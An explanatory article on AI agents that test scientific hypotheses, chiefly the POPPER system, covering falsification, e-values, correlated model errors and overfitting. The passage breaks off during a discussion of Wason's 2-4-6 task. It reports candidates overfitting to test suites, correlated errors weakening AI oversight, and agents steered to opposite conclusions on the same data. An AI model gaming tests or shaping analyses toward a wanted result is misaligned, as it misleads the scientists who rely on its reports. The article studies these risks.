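# AI agents that design tests to falsify scientific hypotheses, and the risk of overfitting to those tests

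## When a passed test is evidence for a hypothesis

Scientists test a hypothesis by predicting what they should observe if it is true and checking whether they do. AI agents, programs that use a language model to plan a task, run code and analyse data, now do parts of this work. One agent, the proposer, can propose hypotheses while another, the tester, designs tests to try to show that they are wrong. The candidate is the hypothesis, program or method being tested, and the test suite is the set of tests it must pass to be accepted.

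Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, give a typical example, the hypothesis that the gene VAV1 regulates the production of interleukin-2, a protein that immune cells use as a signal. Nobody can observe this regulation directly, so the tester has to derive a measurable prediction from the hypothesis. If VAV1 regulates interleukin-2, immune cells in which the gene no longer works should make a different amount of the protein. A laboratory can test this by comparing cells with and without a working copy. If the amounts are the same, the result is evidence against the hypothesis. If they differ, the hypothesis passes the test, and the tester still has to work out how much more anyone should believe it.

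An oracle is whatever determines the right outcome of a test. In this example, it is the laboratory measurement. In software, it can be a reference program, and in some fields only an expert can serve as the oracle.

### Falsification, severity and background assumptions

In *Popper's Deductivism*, an excerpt from *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, the philosopher Karl Popper (1959) argues that observations can contradict a general claim but never establish it. For example, no number of white swans shows that all swans are white. He concludes that scientists should deduce predictions from a theory, preferably ones that existing theories contradict, and compare them with experiment. A false prediction falsifies the theory, while a true one means only that there is no reason yet to discard it. Popper calls a theory that has survived severe tests "corroborated", but denies that this shows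 it is true or even probable.

In *Severe Testing* (2019), the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo says that a hypothesis has passed a severe test only if the test would probably have refuted it had it been false. *A Bayesian perspective on severity* (van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, 2022) goes through one of her examples. A plant discharges cooling water that should average 150 degrees Fahrenheit, and 153 degrees would be an ecological emergency. A hundred measurements average 152, with a standard error of 1. If the true mean were 150 or lower, more than 97% of such samples would have averaged less than 152, so the claim "hotter than 150" has passed a severe test. If the true mean were 153, only about 16% of samples would have averaged 152 or less, so the same data give the claim "hotter than 153" a severity of only 0.16.

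A failed test does not always mean that the hypothesis is false. Suppose that the cells without VAV1 make just as much interleukin-2 as the others. The gene may have no role, or the editing may have left some working copies, the assay may be too coarse, or a related gene may have taken over. Duhem argued in *Physical Theory and Experiment* that a physicist never tests a hypothesis alone, only together with all the other assumptions behind the prediction and the instruments, and that a failed prediction does not show which of them is wrong. He limited the argument to physics, but later philosophers mostly extend it to every science, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*. The entry compares two episodes from astronomy. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory, supposed that there was an unknown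 planet, and found Neptune. They also supposed that a planet, Vulcan, explained why Mercury strayed from its predicted orbit, but Vulcan did not exist and the fault was in Newton's theory.

Duhem also quotes the physiologist Claude Bernard on experimenters who work only to destroy a theory. Bernard thought they observe as badly as the theory's believers because they keep only the results that suit their purpose. A tester's job is also to refute, so its refutations are evidence against a hypothesis only if its tests are valid, meaning that a true hypothesis would pass them.

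### The likelihood ratio of a test

The likelihood ratio measures how much evidence a passed test provides. It is the probability that a true hypothesis passes, divided by the probability that a false one passes. Multiplying the odds on the hypothesis before the test by this ratio gives the odds after a pass.

Suppose 20% of a proposer's hypotheses are true (odds of 1 to 4). The tester runs twenty tests on a hypothesis, and 95% of true hypotheses and 90% of false ones pass each test. A single pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. If the tests are independent, the ratios multiply, so twenty passes give a ratio of about 2.9 and raise the probability that the hypothesis is true from 20% to about 42%. A single, more discriminating test that 95% of true hypotheses and 10% of false ones pass has a ratio of 9.5, so passing it raises the probability from 20% to about 70%.

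The weak suite also rejects more true hypotheses. A true hypothesis passes all twenty tests only 36% of the time (0.95 to the twentieth power), so a rule that requires passing every test rejects nearly two in three true hypotheses, while the single strong test rejects one in twenty.

In the same calculation, the 5% of true hypotheses that fail represent Duhem's problem: a true hypothesis can fail a test because an assay malfunctions or some other assumption is wrong. A failure on the strong test therefore cuts the probability from 20% to about 1.4%, which is close to refutation but not conclusive. If true hypotheses failed more often, a failure would be weaker evidence against the hypothesis.

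Popper would not accept the 20% prior, because he argued that giving a hypothesis a probability requires a principle of induction, which needs another principle to justify it, and so on. With an AI proposer, the prior can at least be estimated from the share of its earlier hypotheses that turned out to be right, though this assumes that the next batch will resemble the last. The likelihood ratio does not depend on the prior, but it does depend on what "false" covers. Van Dongen and colleagues make this point against Mayo with the claim that 90% of swans are white. One white swan is enough to favour it over the claim that all swans are black, but it takes a large sample to favour it over the claim that fewer than 80% are white. Likewise, a tester's 10% depends on which false hypotheses its proposer tends to produce.

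This is why some natural-looking tests are weak. To test the related claim that the gene ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2, Huang and colleagues' agent proposed checking whether ZAP70 is active in the same tissues as other genes in the interleukin-2 pathway. Genes that work in immune cells tend to be active in the same tissues anyway, so many false claims about such genes would probably pass too. Precise predictions make stronger tests. In an example that Van Dongen and colleagues borrow from the psychologist Paul Meehl, a theory that forecasts rain in Turin on three days next month can come true in 4,060 ways, but one that names the three days can come true in only one.

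### The ceiling set by a shared blind spot

Even many passed tests cannot bring near-certainty if the tester and the proposer share a blind spot, meaning a mistake that both make. Multiplying the ratios wrongly suggests that enough tests always can, even if each is weak. If both agents wrongly believe that a certain cell line behaves like human immune cells, the proposer will build a claim on that belief and the tester will never think of an experiment to check it.

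Let s be the share of false hypotheses whose flaws the tester cannot see. These pass every test it designs. Suppose that the other false hypotheses pass each test with probability q, independently, and that true hypotheses always pass. After n passes the likelihood ratio is

1 / (s + (1 − s)qⁿ).

As n grows, qⁿ shrinks towards zero and the ratio rises towards its upper limit of 1/s. With s = 0.3 the limit is 3.3, so passed tests cannot raise a prior of 20% above about 45%. In the table, q = 0.5.

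| Tests passed | Probability if s = 0 | Probability if s = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33.3% | 27.8% |
| 5 | 88.9% | 43.7% |
| 10 | 99.6% | 45.4% |
| 20 | over 99.99% | 45.5% |

After five tests, a sixth adds almost nothing. Reaching 95% from the same prior would require s to be below about 1.3%.

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found a similar limit in police line-ups. They assumed that 1% of line-ups are biased, so that witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time whether or not he is guilty. If the odds of guilt start even, no number of unanimous witnesses can then raise the probability of guilt to 95%. In their model, the probability eventually falls as more witnesses agree, because real witnesses often fail to recognise a guilty man and a long run without a miss therefore points to a biased line-up. When true hypotheses always pass,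 as in the table, the probability levels off instead of falling.

The size of s for two AI models has to be measured, and the closest measurements concern models that judge statements. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 open-weight models assess the same claims and counted how often two models both accepted a false one. This rate depends on how often each model errs and on how strongly their errors correlate. Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and a second accepts 5%. Both accept 0.5% of false claims if their errors are independent, and 5% if the first model also accepts every false claim the second accepts. If the first model proposes only claims it accepts, the second will accept 5% of the false proposals in the independent case and 50% in the overlapping case. These percentages are the values of s, so the maximum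 likelihood ratio falls from 20 to 2 even though neither model's accuracy has changed.

Gorbett and colleagues found that up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted in their written answers were false. Pairing models from different families hardly helped. When the researchers read verdicts from the models' internal activations, such pairing lowered the correlation of errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly under a second method of reading the activations. None of these models could run an experiment. A tester with a laboratory can learn things that neither model knew, so it may well miss fewer false claims, although it still has to think of the right experiment.

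Adding more testers has the same limit. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority of 100 human annotators. The nine models together carried about as much information as two independent voters. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, while unanimous independent voters of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The earlier calculation is therefore generous in treating the twenty tests as independent. If all twenty repeat one check in different words, passing them raises the probability from 20% to about 21%.

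Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves a ceiling of the same form. If all the models fail together on some fraction of problems, no vote among them and no rule for choosing between their answers can be right on more than the remaining fraction. On a set of competition mathematics problems, all 67 models in Chen's pool missed the same 5.2%. Correlations between pairs of models predicted about 2.3%, so pairwise measurements can understate what a whole panel of testers misses, though the observed rate rests on only 17 problems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) both report that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

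The agents also cannot determine s by comparing their results. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) shows that averaging does not remove an error common to all evaluators, and that the error cannot be detected from their scores or disagreements without an outside reference or further assumptions. An experiment can serve as that reference. So can planting a known error in a candidate to see whether the tester finds it, but this only measures how often the tester misses the kinds of error that someone thought to plant.

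### Two kinds of overfitting

The calculations so far apply only to a candidate that is fixed before testing begins. In practice, a proposer may submit many versions or revise one until it passes. The candidate can then overfit to the test suite, which means that it passes those tests without having the property they should measure.

Selection alone can cause overfitting to the tests. If each false variant of a hypothesis has a 5% chance of passing the suite, and the proposer submits 50 independent false variants, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Rubin (2026), in *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach*, discusses the statistical version, in which a researcher runs 20 tests at the 5% level and reports only the significant one. The chance of at least one false positive is up to 64%. Mayo considers this the procedure's real error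 rate. Rubin replies that a researcher who draws a conclusion about only one hypothesis has had one chance to be wrong about it, so the error rate for that conclusion is still 5%.

When an AI proposes the hypotheses, much of this dispute is about the prior. Suppose there is a 20% chance that one of the 50 variants is true, so each variant starts at 0.4%. If true variants pass the test 95% of the time and false ones 5%, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 19, just as it would for a lone candidate, and raises a variant's probability to about 7%. Someone who sees only the survivor and mistakenly assigns it the whole 20% prior, unaware of the other 49, will arrive at 83%.

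Revision does weaken the test itself. A proposer that learns which test it failed can patch the candidate for that test and resubmit. After enough rounds, a false candidate may pass almost as often as a true one, and the likelihood ratio falls towards 1. This is overfitting, which Hitchcock and Sober use in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* to explain why a theory usually earns more credit for predicting new data than for fitting data that went into it. The usual protection is a held-out test that neither agent could see or use while working on the candidate, though it protects less each time it is reused.

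Data analysis gives an agent particularly wide room to select results. Fa and Culjak (2026) observe in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* that wrong programs fail when run, whereas an agent reanalysing a fixed dataset can try one defensible method after another without collecting new data. They gave two agents the same US health survey. One had to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, the other had to find no link, and both succeeded. The first reported a depression score 0.045 points lower for every extra 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre of blood. The second reported practically zero, but its margin of error, −0.05 to +0.06 on the same scale, included the first agent's estimate. Its analysis was too imprecise to detect an effect of that size, and a tester can easily "refute" almost any hypothesis this way.

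A tester can also overfit its suite to the candidates it has already seen, or to its own ideas about how a hypothesis might fail. Suppose it develops its tests on 40 known false candidates until only two of them pass. If true candidates pass 95% of the time, the suite appears to have a likelihood ratio of 19. Now suppose half of a new proposer's false candidates have kinds of flaws that none of the 40 had. If all of those pass and the other half still pass 5% of the time, 52.5% of the false candidates pass. The likelihood ratio is then 1.8, and a pass raises a 20% prior to 31% instead of 83%. This can happen even if no one games the suite and the two agents share no mistakes. Holding back some of the tester's own tests would not expose the problem, because the same 40 candidates shaped them all. Exposing it requires false candidates with kinds of flaws that the tester has not seen.

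## POPPER: statistical error control for tests designed by agents

The VAV1 and ZAP70 hypotheses come from POPPER, a system Huang and colleagues built because AI models now generate more hypotheses than scientists can check by hand. It takes a hypothesis in ordinary language, designs and runs a series of statistical tests, and either declares the hypothesis validated or does not. If the hypothesis is false and three assumptions hold, the probability that POPPER validates it is at most α, a limit the user sets in advance. Huang and colleagues set it at 10%.

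An agent that keeps inventing tests will eventually find one that a false hypothesis passes. POPPER's statistics are meant to correct for this.

### From a hypothesis to a p-value

In principle POPPER could order laboratory experiments or run simulations, but the version that Huang and colleagues evaluated only analyses existing data. Its biology data consist of 22 tables with about 85 million records. They include data on how active each gene is in different human tissues, which proteins bind to each other and which genetic variants are associated with which traits.

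Each hypothesis has a null hypothesis, that the claimed relationship does not exist. For ZAP70, it is that the gene does not regulate interleukin-2. A design agent reads the hypothesis, the table descriptions and the results of any earlier tests, then proposes a narrower claim that can be tested against the data, for example that ZAP70 tends to be active in the same tissues as other genes in the interleukin-2 pathway. The narrower claim has its own null hypothesis, in this case that there is no such correlation. Before submitting the test, the agent criticises and revises it, with instructions to check whether the test repeats an earlier one, whether the tables contain the necessary data, and whether the test's null hypothesis would be true if the main one were.

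The design agent is not supposed to see the data it is about to test, because it could then look for a striking pattern first and propose a test for it. Huang and colleagues write that the agent sees only the names and descriptions of rows and columns, but their prompt also includes example rows from each table.

Another language model, the relevance checker, scores each proposal from 0.1 to 1.0, and POPPER discards proposals that score too low. In a run on the gene GRAP2, POPPER kept a proposal that scored 0.8 and discarded one that scored 0.6.

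An execution agent then carries out the test. It writes and runs Python code, inspects and cleans the data, chooses a statistical method and returns a p-value. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the test's null hypothesis is true. POPPER combines it with the p-values from earlier rounds and stops if the evidence is strong enough. If not, the design agent proposes another test, up to a limit of three or five tests, depending on the benchmark.

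### Why POPPER converts p-values to e-values

P-values are hard to combine when the number of tests depends on the results. If the null hypothesis is true, a single p-value falls below 0.1 at most 10% of the time. But an agent that runs up to five independent tests and stops at the first p-value below 0.1 can wrongly reject the null hypothesis 41% of the time.

POPPER therefore converts each p-value into an e-value, a non-negative number that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Jin (2025), in the talk *POPPER*, notes that e-values can be interpreted as wealth. Suppose a gambler starts with £1 and repeatedly bets everything against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the odds are fair or worse, so the gambler has £1 or less on average after any number of bets. This holds even if the gambler uses earlier results to choose each bet and decide when to stop. The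 chance of ending with £10 or more is at most one in ten, because otherwise the average would be above £1. In the same way, POPPER multiplies the e-values and validates the hypothesis once the product reaches 1/α, which is 10 when α is 10%.

The conversion is

e = κp^(κ−1),

where κ is a constant between 0 and 1. If the null hypothesis is true and p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average of e is the integral of this expression from 0 to 1, which is exactly 1 for every κ. The figures in the ZAP70 example fit κ = 0.5, which turns the formula into e = 0.5/√p.

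| p-value | e-value (κ = 0.5) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 2.2 |
| 0.025 | 3.2 |
| 0.01 | 5 |
| 0.0025 | 10 |

A p-value above 0.25 lowers the total, but by no more than half. A single test can validate a hypothesis only if its p-value is 0.0025 or less, which is much stricter than the usual 0.05. Two tests with p-values of 0.025 are also enough.

An e-value limits how often false hypotheses get high scores. Unlike a likelihood ratio, it does not depend on how often true hypotheses get high scores, so that rate has to be measured separately.

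The guarantee rests on three assumptions:

- **Implication.** If the main null hypothesis is true, the null hypothesis of every test is true as well.
- **Valid e-values.** Whatever the agents learned in earlier rounds, each new e-value still averages at most 1 under its null hypothesis. This requires a sound analysis, data that earlier rounds have not used, and models whose training did not include the data.
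- **Stopping.** The decision to stop depends only on the results so far.

POPPER's program enforces the stopping rule, but the other two assumptions depend largely on the judgement of language models. In the final version of their paper, Huang and colleagues write that an arbitrary model would not satisfy those two assumptions.

The GRAP2 run shows how easily an agent can break the second assumption. In the first round, the agent tested whether GRAP2 and interleukin-2 are active in the same tissues and got a p-value of 0.031. For the next round, the relevance checker approved a test that used the same table of tissue measurements to check whether interleukin-2 is absent wherever GRAP2 is. If a chance pattern in that table produced the first result, it would probably favour the hypothesis in the second test too. Multiplying the two e-values would then count some of the evidence twice.

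### The ZAP70 example

Huang and colleagues report the p-values and running totals for four rounds of tests on ZAP70. The e-values below follow from the formula.

| Round | Test | p-value | e-value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the ZAP70 protein bind to components of the interleukin-2 pathway? | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Is ZAP70 active in the same tissues as genes in the pathway? | 0.0088 | 5.33 | 2.67 |
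| 3 | Do genetic variants that change ZAP70's activity also go with changes in the pathway? | none (failed) | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| 4 | Do rare variants that alter the ZAP70 protein go with immune traits related to interleukin-2? | 0.00047 | 23.06 | 30.7 |

The published total is 30.78, and the small difference comes from rounding. It is above 10, so POPPER declared the hypothesis validated.

Huang and colleagues give no e-value for the failed third round. Their total is reproducible only if that round counts as 0.5, the e-value for a p-value of 1. The algorithm in their appendix would skip the failed round, which would give a total of about 61. Both totals pass the threshold, but the choice can matter in other runs. In a footnote to the final version, they warn that ignoring failed rounds can make the e-value invalid if failures are related to the result the test would have given.

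Suppose that an execution agent abandons every analysis that would give a p-value above 0.5. If the null hypothesis is true, half of all rounds fail. Skipping them leaves the total unchanged, so each round multiplies it by 1.21 on average, but the guarantee requires an average of at most 1. Over five rounds, the limit on the false-positive rate rises from 10% to about 26%. Giving each failed round an e-value of 0.5 avoids the problem, because no completed test could have given a lower one.

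The ZAP70 verdict also depends on the second round's tissue comparison, the weak test discussed earlier. If ZAP70 correlates with the interleukin-2 pathway without regulating it, the main null hypothesis is true but the test's null hypothesis is false, which violates the implication assumption. Without the second round's evidence, the total would have been 5.8, and POPPER would have needed another test.

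### What POPPER tries to refute

Despite its name, POPPER tries to refute the null hypothesis rather than the hypothesis it is given. If the main hypothesis is that ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2, the null is that it does not. A low p-value is evidence against the null, and POPPER counts this "falsification" as support for the main hypothesis.

Karl Popper wanted scientists to give up a theory whose predictions turned out false, but POPPER has no lower threshold at which it declares a hypothesis refuted. If tests keep failing to support a hypothesis, the run ends only when the tests run out. In the ZAP70 run, the first test found no sign that the protein binds to the pathway's components, which halved the total, and POPPER validated the hypothesis three rounds later. It was right to continue after that one test, since a gene can regulate a protein without binding to anything in its pathway.

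The prompts blur this difference. One instructs the execution agent to produce "a p-value measuring the falsification of the main hypothesis", although a low p-value supports that hypothesis. In the GRAP2 run, the design agent wrote that a lack of correlation would help to falsify the hypothesis, but in the calculation such a result can at most halve the total. Under another prompt, missing evidence counts as refutation, because the model that writes the final summary must answer "False" whenever the tests fail to reject the null hypothesis, even if it believes the statement is true.

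Jin says that the team adopted Popper's account of how scientists test hypotheses, not necessarily his wider views about what counts as science. But POPPER's method of testing is closer to Mayo's account, in which a hypothesis gains support from a result that would have been unlikely if the hypothesis were false. Huang and colleagues mention an earlier system, CriticAL, that is closer to Popper's own procedure. CriticAL uses a language model to look for discrepancies between a statistical model's predictions and the data, so the statistical model itself can fail the test.

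POPPER openly adds up support for a hypothesis, which departs from Popper but need not be a fault. *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism* lists the difficulty of removing inductive ideas from scientific practice among the problems of falsificationism. But POPPER's name is not evidence that its tests are severe. *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?* (2026), a study of Popper-inspired instructions for coding models, makes the same point about instructions that only mention severity and falsifiability.

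### Measured error rates and power

Huang and colleagues measured how often POPPER validates false hypotheses and how often it validates true ones, which is its power. They used three benchmarks. Two contain claims that a gene regulates one of two immune signals, interleukin-2 or interferon-gamma, with 20 true hypotheses drawn from a laboratory screen that switched genes on and off across the genome. The third, DiscoveryBench, has 86 hypotheses from published research in six fields. One, from archaeology, is that the use of hatchets and swords increased from 1700 BCE while the use of daggers declined. The researchers made hypotheses false by shuffling columns of the data, which removed the claimed relationships.

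Each cell of the table gives the false-positive rate and then the power, averaged over five runs.

| Method | DiscoveryBench | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3% / 63.8% | 8.2% / 58.0% | 8.5% / 59.1% |
| POPPER without the relevance checker | 13.4% / 61.0% | 34.0% / 89.7% | 30.0% / 71.7% |
| POPPER with Fisher's combined test | 31.1% / 74.1% | 26.4% / 80.0% | 17.3% / 65.0% |
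| POPPER with likelihood ratios estimated by the model | 15.2% / 42.8% | 1.6% / 18.5% | 18.0% / 35.7% |
| Coding agent without POPPER's statistics | 7.8% / 38.3% | 0% / 1.0% | 0% / 2.0% |

POPPER's false-positive rates were close to or below the 10% limit. Fisher's combined test, an older method of pooling p-values, exceeded the limit on all three benchmarks because it assumes independent p-values and does not account for stopping early. When the model estimated likelihood ratios directly, the results were too cautious on one benchmark and too lenient on the other two. The plain coding agent rarely validated false hypotheses, but on the two gene benchmarks it validated hardly any true ones either.

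Dividing the power by the false-positive rate gives the likelihood ratio of a "validated" verdict. For POPPER on the interleukin-2 benchmark, this ratio is about 7, which raises a prior of 20% to 64%. Without the relevance checker, the ratio is only 2.6, even though POPPER then validates more of the true hypotheses. A "not validated" verdict is weak evidence that a hypothesis is false. It lowers a prior of 20% to about 10%, and 42% of the true interleukin-2 hypotheses received it, so the summary's answer of "False" is wrong for them.

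A limit on the false-positive rate does not limit the share of validated hypotheses that are false. Huang and colleagues give the example of a set in which 90% of the hypotheses are false. Even if POPPER validates fewer than 5% of the false hypotheses and nearly all the true ones, more than 30% of those it validates may be false. At the rates measured on the interleukin-2 benchmark, the share would be 56%. A user with M hypotheses could test each at the level α/M, which limits the chance of any false positive in the set. A less strict procedure uses the e-values to limit the average share of findings that are false. Huang and colleagues did not evaluate either method with POPPER.

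The results depend heavily on the language model, even when the statistical method is the same. The main results used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, Huang and colleagues measured a false-positive rate of 78% on the interleukin-2 benchmark and a power of 83.5%. The likelihood ratio was therefore about 1.07, so a "validated" verdict gave almost no evidence that a hypothesis was true. OpenAI's o1 had the lowest false-positive rates, 9.1% on DiscoveryBench and 3.1% on interleukin-2, but it validated only 33.6% of the true interleukin-2 hypotheses. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B stayed close to the limit on interleukin-2 but exceeded it on DiscoveryBench, with rates of 14.3% and 14.7% respectively.

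All five models date from 2024. The example code in the *POPPER* software package (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Current models are much better at writing and checking code, so the 78% figure shows how badly the method can fail with a weak model but doesn't show how it would perform today.

Huang and colleagues also compared POPPER with nine computational biologists and bioinformaticians, who received the same data and were not allowed to look up the hypotheses. Each expert tested two of 18 interleukin-2 hypotheses, half of them true. POPPER and the experts both had a reported power of 66.7%, with false-positive rates of 11.1% for POPPER and 22.2% for the experts. Because only nine hypotheses were false, those rates differ by one mistake. A rate of one in nine is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to 48%, so the comparison cannot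 show that the two are equally reliable. The difference in speed is clearer, since POPPER finished 9.7 times faster while running 2.5 times as many statistical tests.

### How the tests went wrong

Huang and colleagues examined 128 runs that reached the wrong conclusion. They had o1 assign each run to one or more types of error, then checked 30 of the labels by hand and agreed with 93% of them. The most common error was misinterpreting a p-value, which happened in 35.9% of the runs. In 28.1% the agent did not find a test that could produce useful evidence, and in 17.2% it chose a test whose result did not follow from the hypothesis. It made mistakes in carrying out the test in 8.6%. Only one run contained invented data or results.

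A test that cannot detect a real relationship makes POPPER miss true hypotheses, while a test that breaks the implication lets false ones through. The relevance checker is meant to stop the second kind of test, but its scoring guide covers how relevant a test is and how much its result would change confidence in the hypothesis, not whether the test's null hypothesis must be true if the main null hypothesis is. A test can be highly relevant and still fail that condition. In the GRAP2 run, the checker gave the tissue correlation a score of 0.8 while noting that correlation does not prove causation. It then gave only 0.6 to a very similar comparison of tissues with high and low interleukin-2 activity, on the grounds that it mostly showed an association.

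Three of the researchers rated 90 proposed tests with the same scoring guide. They rated 77% as strongly relevant, while the checker rated about 85% that way. The correlation between their scores and the checker's was 0.55, so the scores for individual tests often differed.

It also judges only the proposal, before the execution agent runs the analysis. In one false positive, the design agent proposed to test whether genetic variants near the gene RAB39A affect immune traits related to interleukin-2. The execution agent instead looked at variants that affect RAB39A's activity in neutrophils, a type of immune cell that may not produce interleukin-2. It obtained a very low p-value, and POPPER validated the hypothesis that RAB39A regulates interleukin-2, although the result had no bearing on that hypothesis. A second check after the analysis might have caught the change.

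Running several tests can make up for evidence that one test misses. In a run on the gene LCP2, the execution agent wrongly concluded in the first round that the data did not include LCP2 or interleukin-2. Later rounds found the data, and POPPER correctly validated the hypothesis. However, a single spurious p-value below 0.0025 can end a run before any later test can correct it.

### What shuffled data cannot show

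The measured false-positive rates come from data with shuffled columns, and shuffling removes confounding along with the effect being tested. Confounding occurs in the real data when, for example, a gene correlates with interleukin-2 without influencing it, because both are active in immune cells. A test that mistakes such a correlation for regulation will therefore show no problem on the shuffled data but give false positives on the real data.

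Such correlations can easily be strong enough to pass. For example, a correlation of 0.45 across 50 tissues has a p-value of about 0.001 and an e-value of about 15, which is enough to validate a hypothesis in one round. The guarantee does not cover this case because the implication assumption rules it out. The experiment does not show how often the assumption fails in this way.

This also changes how to interpret the relevance checker's success. Jin says that the team shuffled the relevant columns, so tests on other columns could still find real patterns. That is probably why irrelevant tests produced so many false positives without the checker. The fall from 34% to 8.2% shows that the checker removes irrelevant tests, but it is little evidence of how well the checker handles relevant tests that are confounded, such as the tissue correlation it approved for GRAP2.

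Huang and colleagues defend shuffling by arguing that it makes the null hypothesis true regardless of the original data. The alternative would be to leave the data intact and test genes that had no effect in the laboratory screen. Some of those genes might be real regulators that the screen missed, so a few apparent false positives would be correct. Even so, the measured error rate would be closer to the one a biologist would face, and comparing it with the rate on shuffled data would help estimate how much error confounding adds.

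Tests on shuffled data also cannot reveal a problem with the models' training. A model may have been trained on studies of the same public databases and learned which genes correlate. It could then propose a test whose result it can already predict, even though the design agent never sees the data. Huang and colleagues warn that in the extreme case this would amount to severe p-hacking, and they recommend using data that models are unlikely to have met in training. Shuffling removes the learned correlations from the data, so the model gains no advantage from them, and the measured error rate would stay low even if the problem were serious on real data.

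### Reanalysis and new experiments

Fa and Culjak accept that POPPER shows how agents can search for weaknesses in a claim, but object that its "experiments" are analyses of existing data. They argue that further analysis of a fixed dataset mostly adds plausible explanations, whereas a new experiment can rule explanations out. They would treat an agent's findings from such data as hypotheses, not publishable conclusions, unless experiments confirmed them. They cite POPPER's RAB39A error as an example of this problem.

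The two agents that reached opposite conclusions about vitamin D and depression from the same survey both used GPT-5.2-Codex, with detailed prompts written by GPT-5.2. The agent assigned to find a link was told to use the survey's sampling weights and to adjust for age, sex, ethnicity, income, education, body mass index and smoking. The other was told to ignore the survey design and adjust for little more than age and sex, with the suggestion that it restrict the sample to groups such as people with higher incomes. Each could try one more analysis if the first did not give the desired answer. The demonstration shows that a model can write two defensible-looking plans that lead to opposite conclusions, but not how often an agent without an assigned conclusion would choose a misleading plan.

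POPPER's e-values would not have resolved the disagreement. The first agent's p-value of 0.0006 gives an e-value of about 20, which is enough on its own to validate a hypothesis. The second agent's p-value of 0.855 gives 0.54. Multiplying the two would still give 11, although POPPER's assumptions do not allow this for two analyses of the same data. If the hypothesis is that vitamin D protects against depression, even a valid p-value for the association would not be enough. People with depression may spend less time outdoors and get less sunlight, which would lower their vitamin D even if vitamin D had no effect on mood.

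POPPER restricts the choice of analysis more than Fa and Culjak's setup did, because the design agent commits to a test before anyone looks at the data. But the execution agent still chooses the details with the data in view, and it may revise its approach after seeing a result. Huang and colleagues found no signs of p-hacking in the 128 failed runs, which is reassuring about deliberate manipulation. However, an agent can also favour a result through a series of reasonable choices that a reader of the log would accept.

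The argument against reanalysis is weaker when the existing data come from an experiment. If researchers assigned a treatment at random, the randomisation still protects against confounding when an agent analyses the results years later. Inherited variants, as in the last ZAP70 test, offer some of the same protection because an immune condition cannot change the genes a person was born with, although differences in ancestry can still produce misleading results. How the data arose matters most for confounding. New data have another advantage, because neither the agents nor the models' training can have drawn on them when the test was designed.

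Huang and colleagues agree that laboratory work might make their assumptions easier to satisfy, but say they used existing data because of cost and time. Fa and Culjak expect the gap to close as agents gain control of automated laboratories, and point to one in which GPT-5 designed experiments to make protein production cheaper. Until then, they want every claim from an agent's data analysis to come with the agent's best attempt to refute it. Journals would require a runnable copy of the analysis, and reviewers would use their own agents to try to refute the main claim. They argue that lack of time no longer excuses skipping these checks, because agents can both produce and attack an analysis at almost no cost.

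*E-valuator* (2025), which cites POPPER, uses sequential testing to make verifiers more reliable. Verifiers are the models that judge whether an agent's work is correct. The paper is about judging agents rather than designing experiments, so it does not address confounding in the data that POPPER analyses.

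## Rule-discovery games: do models choose tests that could prove them wrong?

POPPER's agents sometimes failed to find a useful test, but with real biological data it is hard to say whether one was available. In a rule-discovery game, the researcher knows the true rule, so can work out whether each test could have refuted the player's hypothesis.

### Wason's 2-4-6 task

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (1960), the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a simple rule about the relation between three numbers. To discover the rule, the students wrote down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and Wason told them whether each set fit. He asked them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order".

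In a typical game, the player might see 2, 4, 6 and suppose that the numbers go up by two. She tries 6, 8, 10, then 20, 22, 24 and 101, 103, 105, and is told that all three fit. She announces her rule and learns that it is wrong. All three sets fit both her rule and the true one, so none of them could have shown her the mistake. Then she tries 2, 4, 7, which should not fit if her rule is right. It does fit, which refutes her rule. The set 6, 4, 2 would not have helped, because it fits neither rule and she would have expected the answer "no".

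Only six students got the rule right at the first announcement. They had tried eight sets on average, compared with 3.7 for the 22 students who first announced a wrong rule. For each student, Wason also divided the number of sets that were incompatible with the student's stated reasons by the number that were compatible. This ratio averaged 1.79 for the six and 0.24 for the others. Being told that a rule was wrong did not always help. One student announced that the middle number is the mean of the other two. After three more sets that fitted this rule, the student announced an algebraically equivalent one, that the difference between the first two numbers, added to the second, gives the third.

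### When a test inside the hypothesis can refute it

Wason thought that these students were seeking confirmation. *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (Klayman and Ha, 1987) argues that they were following a generally reasonable strategy in a game designed to defeat it. Let H be the set of cases that fit the player's hypothesis and R the set that fit the true rule. A positive test is a case inside H, which the player expects to fit the rule, and a negative test is a case outside H, which the player expects not to fit. An unexpected answer to either kind of test refutes the hypothesis, but whether each kind can give an unexpected answer depends on how H and R are related.

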